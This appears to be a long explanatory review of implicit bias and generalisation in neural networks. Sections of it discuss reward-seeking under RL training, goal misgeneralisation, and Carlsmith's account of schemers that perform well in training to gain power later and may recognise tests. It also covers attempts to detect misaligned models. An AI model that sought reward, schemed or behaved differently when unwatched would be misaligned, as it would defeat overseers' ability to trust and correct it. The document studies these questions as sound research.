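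A rough calculation shows why variety then matters. Let p be the logistic function of an adjustable score. Gradient ascent changes the score at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L), so when p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to p². With suitable units and a constant gap, reward-seeking takes off after about 1/p units of training, which is 100 if p starts at 1% and 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%. Now suppose that local skill closes the gap after 10 units of training on a single environment. If the same compute is spread over N environments and local skills don't transfer, closing the gaps takes 10N units, while every step strengthens the general habit. Reward-seeking then takes off before the gaps close if there are more than about 10 environments when p starts at 1%, or about 100 when it starts at 0.1%.

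The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relation. Reward-seeking takes more environments to dominate when it is rarer at the start, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The conclusion depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as local skills. The model also treats reward-seeking as a single trait that an answer either has or lacks, and assumes that local skill doesn't make reward-seeking answers better.

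Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its predictions include the one about variety, that at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on different models and training pipelines.

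If the prediction holds for the largest runs, varying the training data, which usually helps against a spurious feature, could backfire. Adding more environments does not penalise reward-seeking, since a model that correctly anticipates each new grader scores well in the new environments too. Højmark and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that broader training would remove reward-seeking. To use the toy model to decide how much variety is safe, a developer would have to know before the run how often the starting model reasons about reward and how much that reasoning helps. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities first in small language models built for the purpose.

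## Can implicit bias tell us what goals a trained system will have?

A model can earn full reward in training while pursuing something other than what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, reaching the coin and reaching that location earned the same reward, so the reward did not determine which goal the agent learned. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

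The remedy here is to train on levels with the coin in other places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels "distinguishing" and assumes that once developers have identified them, they can train on them with a reward that reliably favours the true goal. If every level available before deployment fits both goals, developers can't do this, and which goal the system learns depends on inductive bias. Distinguishing situations are especially hard to create for one kind of goal.

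### Scheming

Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer in *Scheming AIs* as a model that tries to do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model has to understand that it is in training and how the training works, and it needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards its actions. In the usual story, it performs well so that training won't change this goal.

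He compares schemers with three other types of model. Suppose training rewards collecting gold coins.

| Type of model | What it ultimately wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Coins in this episode | That is its goal |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that goes closely with coins, such as reaching the place where they appear | It gets coins along the way |
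| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Something in the long term, such as as many paperclips as possible | Doing well now helps it gain power later |

All four can earn full reward. Moving the coins would expose the misgeneralised model but not the schemer, which collects coins wherever they are as long as that serves its plan. A test can expose a schemer only if the schemer believes it has a real opportunity to act on its other goal, and a capable schemer may recognise the test.

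Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about three kinds of model: schemers, models that seek influence through deployment more directly, and patchworks of narrower motives. All three can behave nearly as training most favours, so which one emerges depends on what the essay calls "implicit priors". This matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, models that behave nearly identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment.

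However, the rewards may not be exactly equal. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep looking for chances to defect, which could slow it down or cause mistakes. Scheming would then earn less reward, and training would disfavour it for that reason. Carlsmith therefore separates properties that matter because they raise reward from properties that training favours even at equal reward, and only the second kind reflects inductive bias.

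### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out the best-known argument for expecting schemers in four steps:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward: coins, something that goes closely with coins, or reward itself.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
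3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among models that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

He calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because the last step assumes that SGD is about equally likely to pick any of the individual models. He gives the analogy of Bob, who lives in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but may well eat at a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food.

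He is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is informal. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks.

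Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber non-schemer goals, training could still produce a non-schemer. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But a step can rule out schemers only if something in training counts against them, and if they earn exactly the same reward as non-schemers, only inductive bias can.

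### The memorisation objection

Critics object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that memorises can give any output on new inputs. Far more functions memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should find one that memorises.

The earlier experiments on functions of seven bits show how badly this prediction fails. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit the data. Only about one in 220 billion of them is right on at least 90% of the other inputs. Yet networks with a strong enough simplicity bias generalised well when the true function was simple. They could also have computed functions that generalise badly, since networks can fit random labels, and researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but fail on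 new inputs.

This refutes the strict argument, because we can't infer which function SGD will find from what most possible functions are like. It is weaker evidence against the hazy argument. Suppose a town has ten cinemas for every golf course, and Bob went golfing last week. We can infer that he doesn't choose his leisure activities by counting venues, but not whether he likes Chinese food. Similarly, good generalisation shows that SGD is strongly biased towards some functions, but not that it is biased towards non-schemers. A schemer could have learned general skills rather than memorised its training data, and apply those skills to the same long-term goal in training and deployment.

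The critics reply that the hazy argument still spreads probability over a vague set of possibilities without justifying the spread. Before deep learning succeeded, an equally hazy argument would have made overfitting seem likely. Some critics put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Much of the disagreement is about what to believe without evidence, and good evidence about which goals SGD favours could change either side's view.

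### Goals, functions or weights

The strength of the counting argument depends on what we count. Counting goals assumes that a model keeps its goal in something like a separate slot, which could hold any goal while the rest of the model stayed the same. Training might instead produce a collection of habits that only roughly resembles pursuing one goal. Counting functions leads to the false prediction about memorisation.

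The volume of weights is a better candidate, because many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and random interpolators do generalise to some extent. Counting by volume can also reverse the answer. Suppose 25 weights store a model's goal and each can take 16 values, which allows 16^25, or 2^100, goals. A non-schemer needs one exact setting of these weights, while a schemer can use any of them, so schemers have 2^100 times as much volume.

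Now suppose a schemer's extra reasoning requires exact values for 30 other weights, which a non-schemer can leave free. That divides the schemers' volume by 16^30, or 2^120, leaving them with about a millionth of the non-schemers' volume. If the extra reasoning requires exact values for only 20 weights, schemers have about a million times the non-schemers' volume.

Nobody knows the actual numbers. Critics of the counting argument say that every additional computation constrains more weights. Defenders answer that a capable model already has general planning abilities, which it could use to work out what training rewards. A model without a long-term goal might have to store a detailed description of what training rewards, which also takes weights.

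### Measuring volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure such volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their method starts at a network's trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's behaviour has changed by a fixed amount. It repeats this in many directions and calculates the volume from the distances travelled.

The calculation raises each distance to the power of the number of weights, so small differences in distance become enormous differences in volume. With a million weights, a distance 1% longer corresponds to a volume about 10^4321 times larger. A few unusually long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how accurate their estimates are. For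 Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that randomly drawn weights would behave like the trained ones.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit its training images but do badly on others. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, as they predicted. The difference was visible even on training images that both networks classified equally well, which raised the hope that volume could reveal scheming or other hidden behaviour.

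In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, tested it on language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Random changes to the weights altered the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less on average than the aligned models' behaviour, the opposite of what the group had expected, and the method separated the two kinds of model poorly. Adding noise to the models' internal activations separated them much better. The group stopped pursuing the approach because of these results and earlier negative results on using volume to study inductive biases.

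### The simplicity argument

A related argument relies on a preference for simple models:

1. SGD favours simpler models among those that earn high reward.
2. So many goals can motivate scheming that the simplest of them is probably simpler than any goal a non-schemer could have.
3. The models are otherwise equally complex.
4. SGD therefore favours schemers.

Carlsmith points out that "simple" is ambiguous here too. Some people call a possibility simple just because it is probable, which makes the argument circular. He focuses on a different measure of simplicity, the number of weights a network needs to do what it does.

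On that measure, he argues, the advantage is tiny. A schemer still needs the weights that represent honesty or reward, because it needs those concepts to do well in training. It can do without only the weights that mark one of its concepts as the goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one weight per bit, the saving is about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

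But a tiny share of the network could make a large difference to the probability. In the seven-bit experiments, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the chance that random weights would compute a function. If training favoured simple goals that strongly, a goal that was 50 bits simpler would make a schemer about 10^15 times as likely. An extra 50 bits of machinery for scheming would cancel this advantage, so the conclusion depends heavily on the third step. Carlsmith doubts that step because a schemer's additional reasoning may need additional weights. He guesses that the overall disadvantages of this reasoning, including worse performance, substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal.

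The argument also oddly implies that if simplicity decides the goal and maximising hydrogen is the simplest long-term goal, training a model to get gold coins should give it the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical, and suggests that goals prominent in training might be easier for a model to learn. But that would also favour the intended goal and reward-seeking. Strong pressure towards simplicity also weakens the usual reason for scheming, because good performance doesn't protect a model's goal if training keeps simplifying it however well the model performs.

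Networks tend to learn functions that are simple in the sense of low frequency, meaning that their outputs change slowly as the input changes. This seems to count against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when subtle clues suggest that nobody is watching. But it is weak evidence about language models, which already learn to change an answer completely when someone adds the word "not".

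### From norms to goals

The theorems about implicit bias don't resolve these arguments because they describe margins, norms and ranks. Researchers can calculate the norm of a network's weights, but they have no formula for deriving the network's goal from those weights. Some alignment researchers therefore think inductive bias, as theorists usually study it, is too low-level to explain scheming.

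Emergent misalignment is the closest link so far between norms and something like a goal, since a preference for smaller weight changes may explain why harmful behaviour spreads. One proposal is to study such tendencies directly by training a model on a narrow signal, such as bad medical advice, and testing a broader trait, such as whether it gives harmful answers elsewhere. Researchers would then change one part of training, for instance by filtering the pretraining text, and see whether the trait changes. This method doesn't require a theory of how weights encode goals, but it relies on behaviour, so a scheming model that recognised the test could still pass.

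### Testing the effect of training choices

UK AISI includes the central question in the research agenda of its Alignment Project: which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly push a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour? If developers could forecast that a particular step size schedule would lead to harmful behaviour, they could intervene before paying for the run. The agenda also asks:

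- whether models learn most of their goal-like representations during particular periods of training;
- whether the learning coefficient λ, or another measure of complexity, can predict sudden changes in honesty;
- whether some statistic can reveal a goal that a model is concealing during reinforcement learning, and at what scale that statistic would rise sharply;
- what developers would need to record during training to detect afterwards that a model had developed its own internal objective.

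The closest experiment so far concerns emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach better-aligned solutions. They found no strong example of a run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, but the model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The result doesn't show that schedules never matter, and it doesn't concern scheming.

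No published experiment appears to vary the optimiser or architecture, hold training performance equal, and measure deception. The coin task would be a manageable place to start. Researchers could train many seeds with each optimiser until the agents scored equally well, then move the coin and count how many agents followed it. That would show whether the optimiser affects ordinary goal misgeneralisation. This design would be harder to use for scheming, because a model capable of scheming might behave well in the final test too.

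## What stops the theory from predicting how a new model will generalise?

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Researchers hoped to find a similar rule for neural networks, with some function R of the weights such that training always ends at the exact fit with the smallest R. An engineer could then use R and the training data to work out a model's answers to new inputs before training it. However, researchers have proved that no useful R exists for some very small models.

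### A prediction that grows without limit

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) studies the problem of completing a 2×2 matrix. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, x, is missing from the training data. The model is a product of two or more matrices, and the top-left entry of that product is its prediction for x.

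| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every value of x fits the data. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, and minimising any other norm still keeps x within a fixed range. But the two singular values always multiply to 1, so the matrix gets close to rank 1 only if x becomes very large. A preference for small norms and a preference for low rank therefore lead to opposite predictions.

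The model is a 2×2 matrix with top-left entry x, bottom-right entry d, and off-diagonal entries b and c, so its determinant is xd − bc. Razin and Cohen proved that training often drives x towards infinity.

1. Under gradient flow, the determinant never changes sign. If it starts positive, xd stays larger than bc.
2. As the model fits the data, bc approaches 1 and d approaches 0.
3. The size of x must therefore exceed roughly 1/|d|. When d is 0.1, x is above 10, and when d is 0.01, x is above 100.

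Common random initialisations give a positive determinant half the time, and shrinking the starting weights doesn't change its sign. The proof assumes that the layers start balanced, with matching singular values, and that the loss approaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved the second assumption only for one kind of two-layer initialisation. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, x also grew in deeper products.

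The result doesn't require an observed entry to be exactly 0. If that entry is 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, x ends at 100 or more, whereas the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01.

Low rank describes these solutions better than any norm does. Razin and Cohen found a similar preference for low rank in experiments on tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. They suggested that a suitable definition of rank for modern networks might explain why those networks generalise. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* develops this idea.

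### One neuron and three examples

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves that for a single ReLU neuron, no function of the weights, whether it measures norm, rank or anything else, can predict which of the solutions that fit the data gradient flow reaches from zero weights. The proof uses training inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples exactly for any s ≤ 0.

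Early in training the second weight rises, which makes the neuron's output on the third input too high. Training then pushes the third weight down until the neuron switches off on that input, after which the third weight stops changing. A larger γ makes this push stronger, so s ends at about −0.04 when γ is 1, −0.11 when γ is 2 and −0.21 when γ is 5.

Changing γ from 1 to 5 doesn't change the set of weights that fit the data. If training always minimised some R, all three end points would minimise R over that same set, so R would be equal at all three. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to show that R must be constant over all non-zero weights, so it cannot favour one exact fit over another.

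An approximate rule is still possible, because the neuron's final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the training data exactly. That bound can be enough to guarantee good results on ordinary test data, but not to predict the neuron's output on a particular unusual input.

One could also let R depend on the training data, but this dependence needs some restriction. Otherwise, one could set R to 0 at whatever weights training reached and 1 everywhere else, which would predict nothing.

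A penalty can also fail to explain why SGD generalises well, even when theory guarantees that it will. In convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global one, standard theory guarantees that after one pass through T examples, SGD's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs convex problems in which a broad class of penalties cannot explain this success, even if the penalty is tailored to the source of the data. In one construction, SGD picks arbitrarily from a set of solutions with the same training loss and the same penalty. The set is so large that knowing a solution belongs to it gives no guarantee about how well it does on new data. Because these problems are artificial, they show that the explanation can fail but not how often it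 does.

### Bounds on test error

Theorists can also try to bound the test error without identifying the solution. Most bounds for neural networks rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and test error are close for every function in some class at once, including whichever one training produces. To account for implicit bias, theorists restrict the class, for example to networks whose weights stay near their starting values.

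Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how uniform convergence bounds on test error change with the number of training examples, m. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a large margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

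The bounds grew because training on more data moved the weights further from their starting values and increased the norms of the weight matrices. The problem was less severe with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers another possible cause, that margins are unusually large only around the training examples, but reports no strong evidence for it.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence bounds can fail to explain generalisation even when they take full account of implicit bias. In their examples, which include a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below a small ε. After they restricted the class to these classifiers, the tightest uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error was still at least 1 − ε, or 99 percentage points if ε is 1%.

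The class of classifiers that the bound covers includes those learned from other training sets. For a typical training set, at least one of these misclassifies nearly every example in that set but is almost perfect on new data. The bound has to hold for that classifier too, even though training on this set produced a different one. The proof doesn't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the wider evidence on whether uniform convergence applies to practical networks is mixed and leaves the question unresolved.

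Most of these bounds also apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. A perfect bound of this kind could have predicted the pneumonia network's good performance at the two original hospital systems, but not its drop in performance in Indiana.

### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

Better mathematics cannot remove the need for assumptions about the data. In the earlier example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, equal numbers of the functions that fitted the training data gave each possible output for a new input. The same holds for any finite number of inputs and outputs, so every learner's average accuracy on unseen inputs, taken over all functions with k possible outputs, is exactly 1/k. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

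The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner can beat chance only if its inductive bias suits the problem. They don't imply that all learners are equally good in practice, because real problems are not spread evenly over all possible functions.

Limiting a model's capacity doesn't ensure that it generalises. In the same example, f(x) = x belongs to a family of 361 straight lines, and the cubic that fits the same three points belongs to a family of 361 cubics that all begin x³ − 4x². A bound based on the number of functions is the same for both families, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that each family fits most data from the other badly.

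Past experience alone can't justify a bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function of these numbers and survives a day only if it returns the number it receives. They receive 4, 8 and 11 on the first three days. If every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will return a new number correctly. The survivors do better than chance only if suitable functions were already more common in the original population.

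One proposal is a preference for short programs, where "short" depends on the information the learner already has. The ideal version cannot be computed, so an engineer cannot use it to predict what a particular network will do. A theory that predicts generalisation will need to describe the data as well as the training procedure.

### The theorems' assumptions and real training

Some theorems do identify the solution, or at least narrow it down, but under conditions that large training runs rarely meet.

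| Assumption | Where theorists use it | Real training |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues forever | Margin theorems | Runs stop while the direction of the weights is still changing |
| Steps are infinitely small | Woodworth and colleagues; Chizat and Bach | Steps are often large enough to affect which solutions are stable |
| The model can fit every example | Minimum-norm and margin theorems | Language-model pretraining ends with a loss well above zero |
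| The network is infinitely wide | Chizat and Bach; the lazy limit | Widths are far smaller than the number of training examples |
| The network is homogeneous | Lyu and Li | Residual connections, normalisation and attention break this condition |
| Starting weights are tiny | Results on sparse and low-rank solutions | Standard starting weights are larger |
| The optimiser is plain gradient descent | Most of these theorems | Large models use Adam or similar optimisers, small batches and weight decay |

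A conclusion can still be true when its assumptions fail. For example, Vardi describes a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier can generalise well long before it approaches the maximum margin, because it soon has a large enough margin on most of the training data.

Other conclusions are less reliable because they assume infinite training time or infinite width. For certain diagonal networks trained to classify, the starting weights don't affect the solution reached after infinite time. But if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10^(−10), large enough starting weights lead to a different kind of solution. As for infinite width, Simon and colleagues note that a model with unlimited weights and a fixed dataset can fit everything, so this limit doesn't describe how performance improves as real models grow.

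### Measuring the bias of a trained network

Researchers have also tried to measure implicit regularisation directly. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the final weights minimise L + R, where L is the loss and R is an unknown penalty. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so ∇R = −∇L. The researchers choose a form for R, such as (λ/2)‖w‖², and find the λ that comes closest to satisfying this equation.

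In the running example, w1 + 2w2 = 5, one step of size 0.1 from zero reaches (0.5, 1). At that point −∇L is (2.5, 5), 5 times the weights, so λ is 5. After two steps λ is 1.67, and after three it is 0.71. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as penalising large weights, and the equivalent penalty gets weaker as training continues.

The method recovered several effects that were already known:

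- in ReLU networks, it measured explicit penalties accurately unless they were very strong or very weak;
- in linear regression, it reproduced the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping;
- in networks trained on MNIST, it recovered the strength of the penalty on steep gradients that Barrett and Dherin derived for finite steps.

It was less successful with dropout. Rudoler and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with dropout and fitted a penalty on squared weights to each. They then retrained the networks from the same starting weights, with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither. All the networks classified every training image correctly, so the penalty did not reproduce whatever made the dropout networks generalise better.

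The method is also poorly suited to explaining why gradient descent reaches one exact fit rather than another. At an exact fit ∇L is zero, so the equation gives λ = 0. In the running example, researchers using the method would find no penalty at (1, 2), although gradient descent from zero reached the shortest of all exact fits. They can instead compare each training step with a reference path, as they did for Barrett and Dherin's penalty. That reference path was gradient flow, which has an implicit bias of its own that researchers cannot detect from the comparison.

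For a large language model, researchers would also have to separate the effects of several datasets, objectives and training stages. The final weights alone don't contain enough information to do this, so outside researchers may be unable to apply the method to a model even if its weights are public.

In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how training divides its updates among parts of a network. They compared runs at equal training loss to separate lasting differences from differences in training speed. One setting they varied was an exponent p, which controls how strongly the optimiser evens out step sizes across weights. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.1, their steps are in the ratio 10 to 1 when p is 0, about 3 to 1 when p is ¼, and 1 to 1 when p is ½, as in Adam.

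In controlled experiments, most differences due to step size disappeared when runs were compared at equal loss, while those due to p remained. On CIFAR-100, a larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones. These measurements help distinguish settings that change the speed of training from those that change its path, but they don't identify the rule a network has learned. They also don't show that step size is harmless, because Zhang and colleagues measured how updates were divided, while the earlier results on step size concerned the curvature of the solution.

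### Is a predictive theory possible?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They point to five kinds of evidence: models that researchers can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of hyperparameters, and behaviour that different networks share. They expect the theory to resemble physics, with accurate predictions of average quantities instead of worst-case guarantees.

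The test loss of a family of models falls predictably, following a power law, as developers add data, computing power or weights. If the exponent for data is 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by about 0.79. Developers already use these scaling laws to plan training runs, but no theory can reliably calculate the exponents in advance.

Sceptics object that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has provided many new regularities to explain, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable models are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone understands the whole, as with the rules for copying step sizes from small models to large ones.

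Some sceptics say the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs one, alongside a theory of how networks learn from data. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that AI is unlikely to do this suddenly on its own, and that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. Their forecast looks less secure as AI does more mathematical research, but the argument about oversight doesn't depend on it.

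The most serious objection to using the theory to control what a model learns is that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to describe behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary but accept that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology. Their best evidence concerns quantities averaged over many weights or examples, such as loss and sharpness. Two models can match on these averages and still respond differently to an unusual input.

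Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers widely believe training favours simple functions, but have described this preference precisely only in very specific settings. They leave open the central question of whether networks minimise any single measure of complexity and, if so, whether it is program length, circuit size, weight norm or something else.

### What the missing pieces would allow

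The first six rows below draw on open problems that Simon and colleagues list. The last concerns the limits of existing bounds.

| Missing piece | What an engineer could do with it |
|---|---|
| The measure of complexity that training minimises, if there is one | Calculate which of two rules a network will learn when both fit the data |
| A description of the structure in real data | Find likely spurious features and choose examples to counter them before training |
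| A link between curvature and learned features | Choose a step size for the features it produces as well as for speed |
| An explanation of why optimisers differ | Choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it reaches |
| A precise definition of a feature | State some desired properties as conditions on a network's internal workings and check them |
| Conditions under which different networks learn the same thing | Test a small model on unusual inputs and rely on the results for a large one |
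| Useful bounds for data from new sources | Estimate how far conditions can change before a model becomes unreliable |

The grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues offer a manageable test for such a theory. Given the architecture, settings and training sentences, it should predict how many of 50 models, each trained from a different random seed, will learn the hierarchical rule. Because results vary with the seed, a correct theory might not predict each run, but predicting the proportion would still help an engineer choose between two training plans before paying for either.
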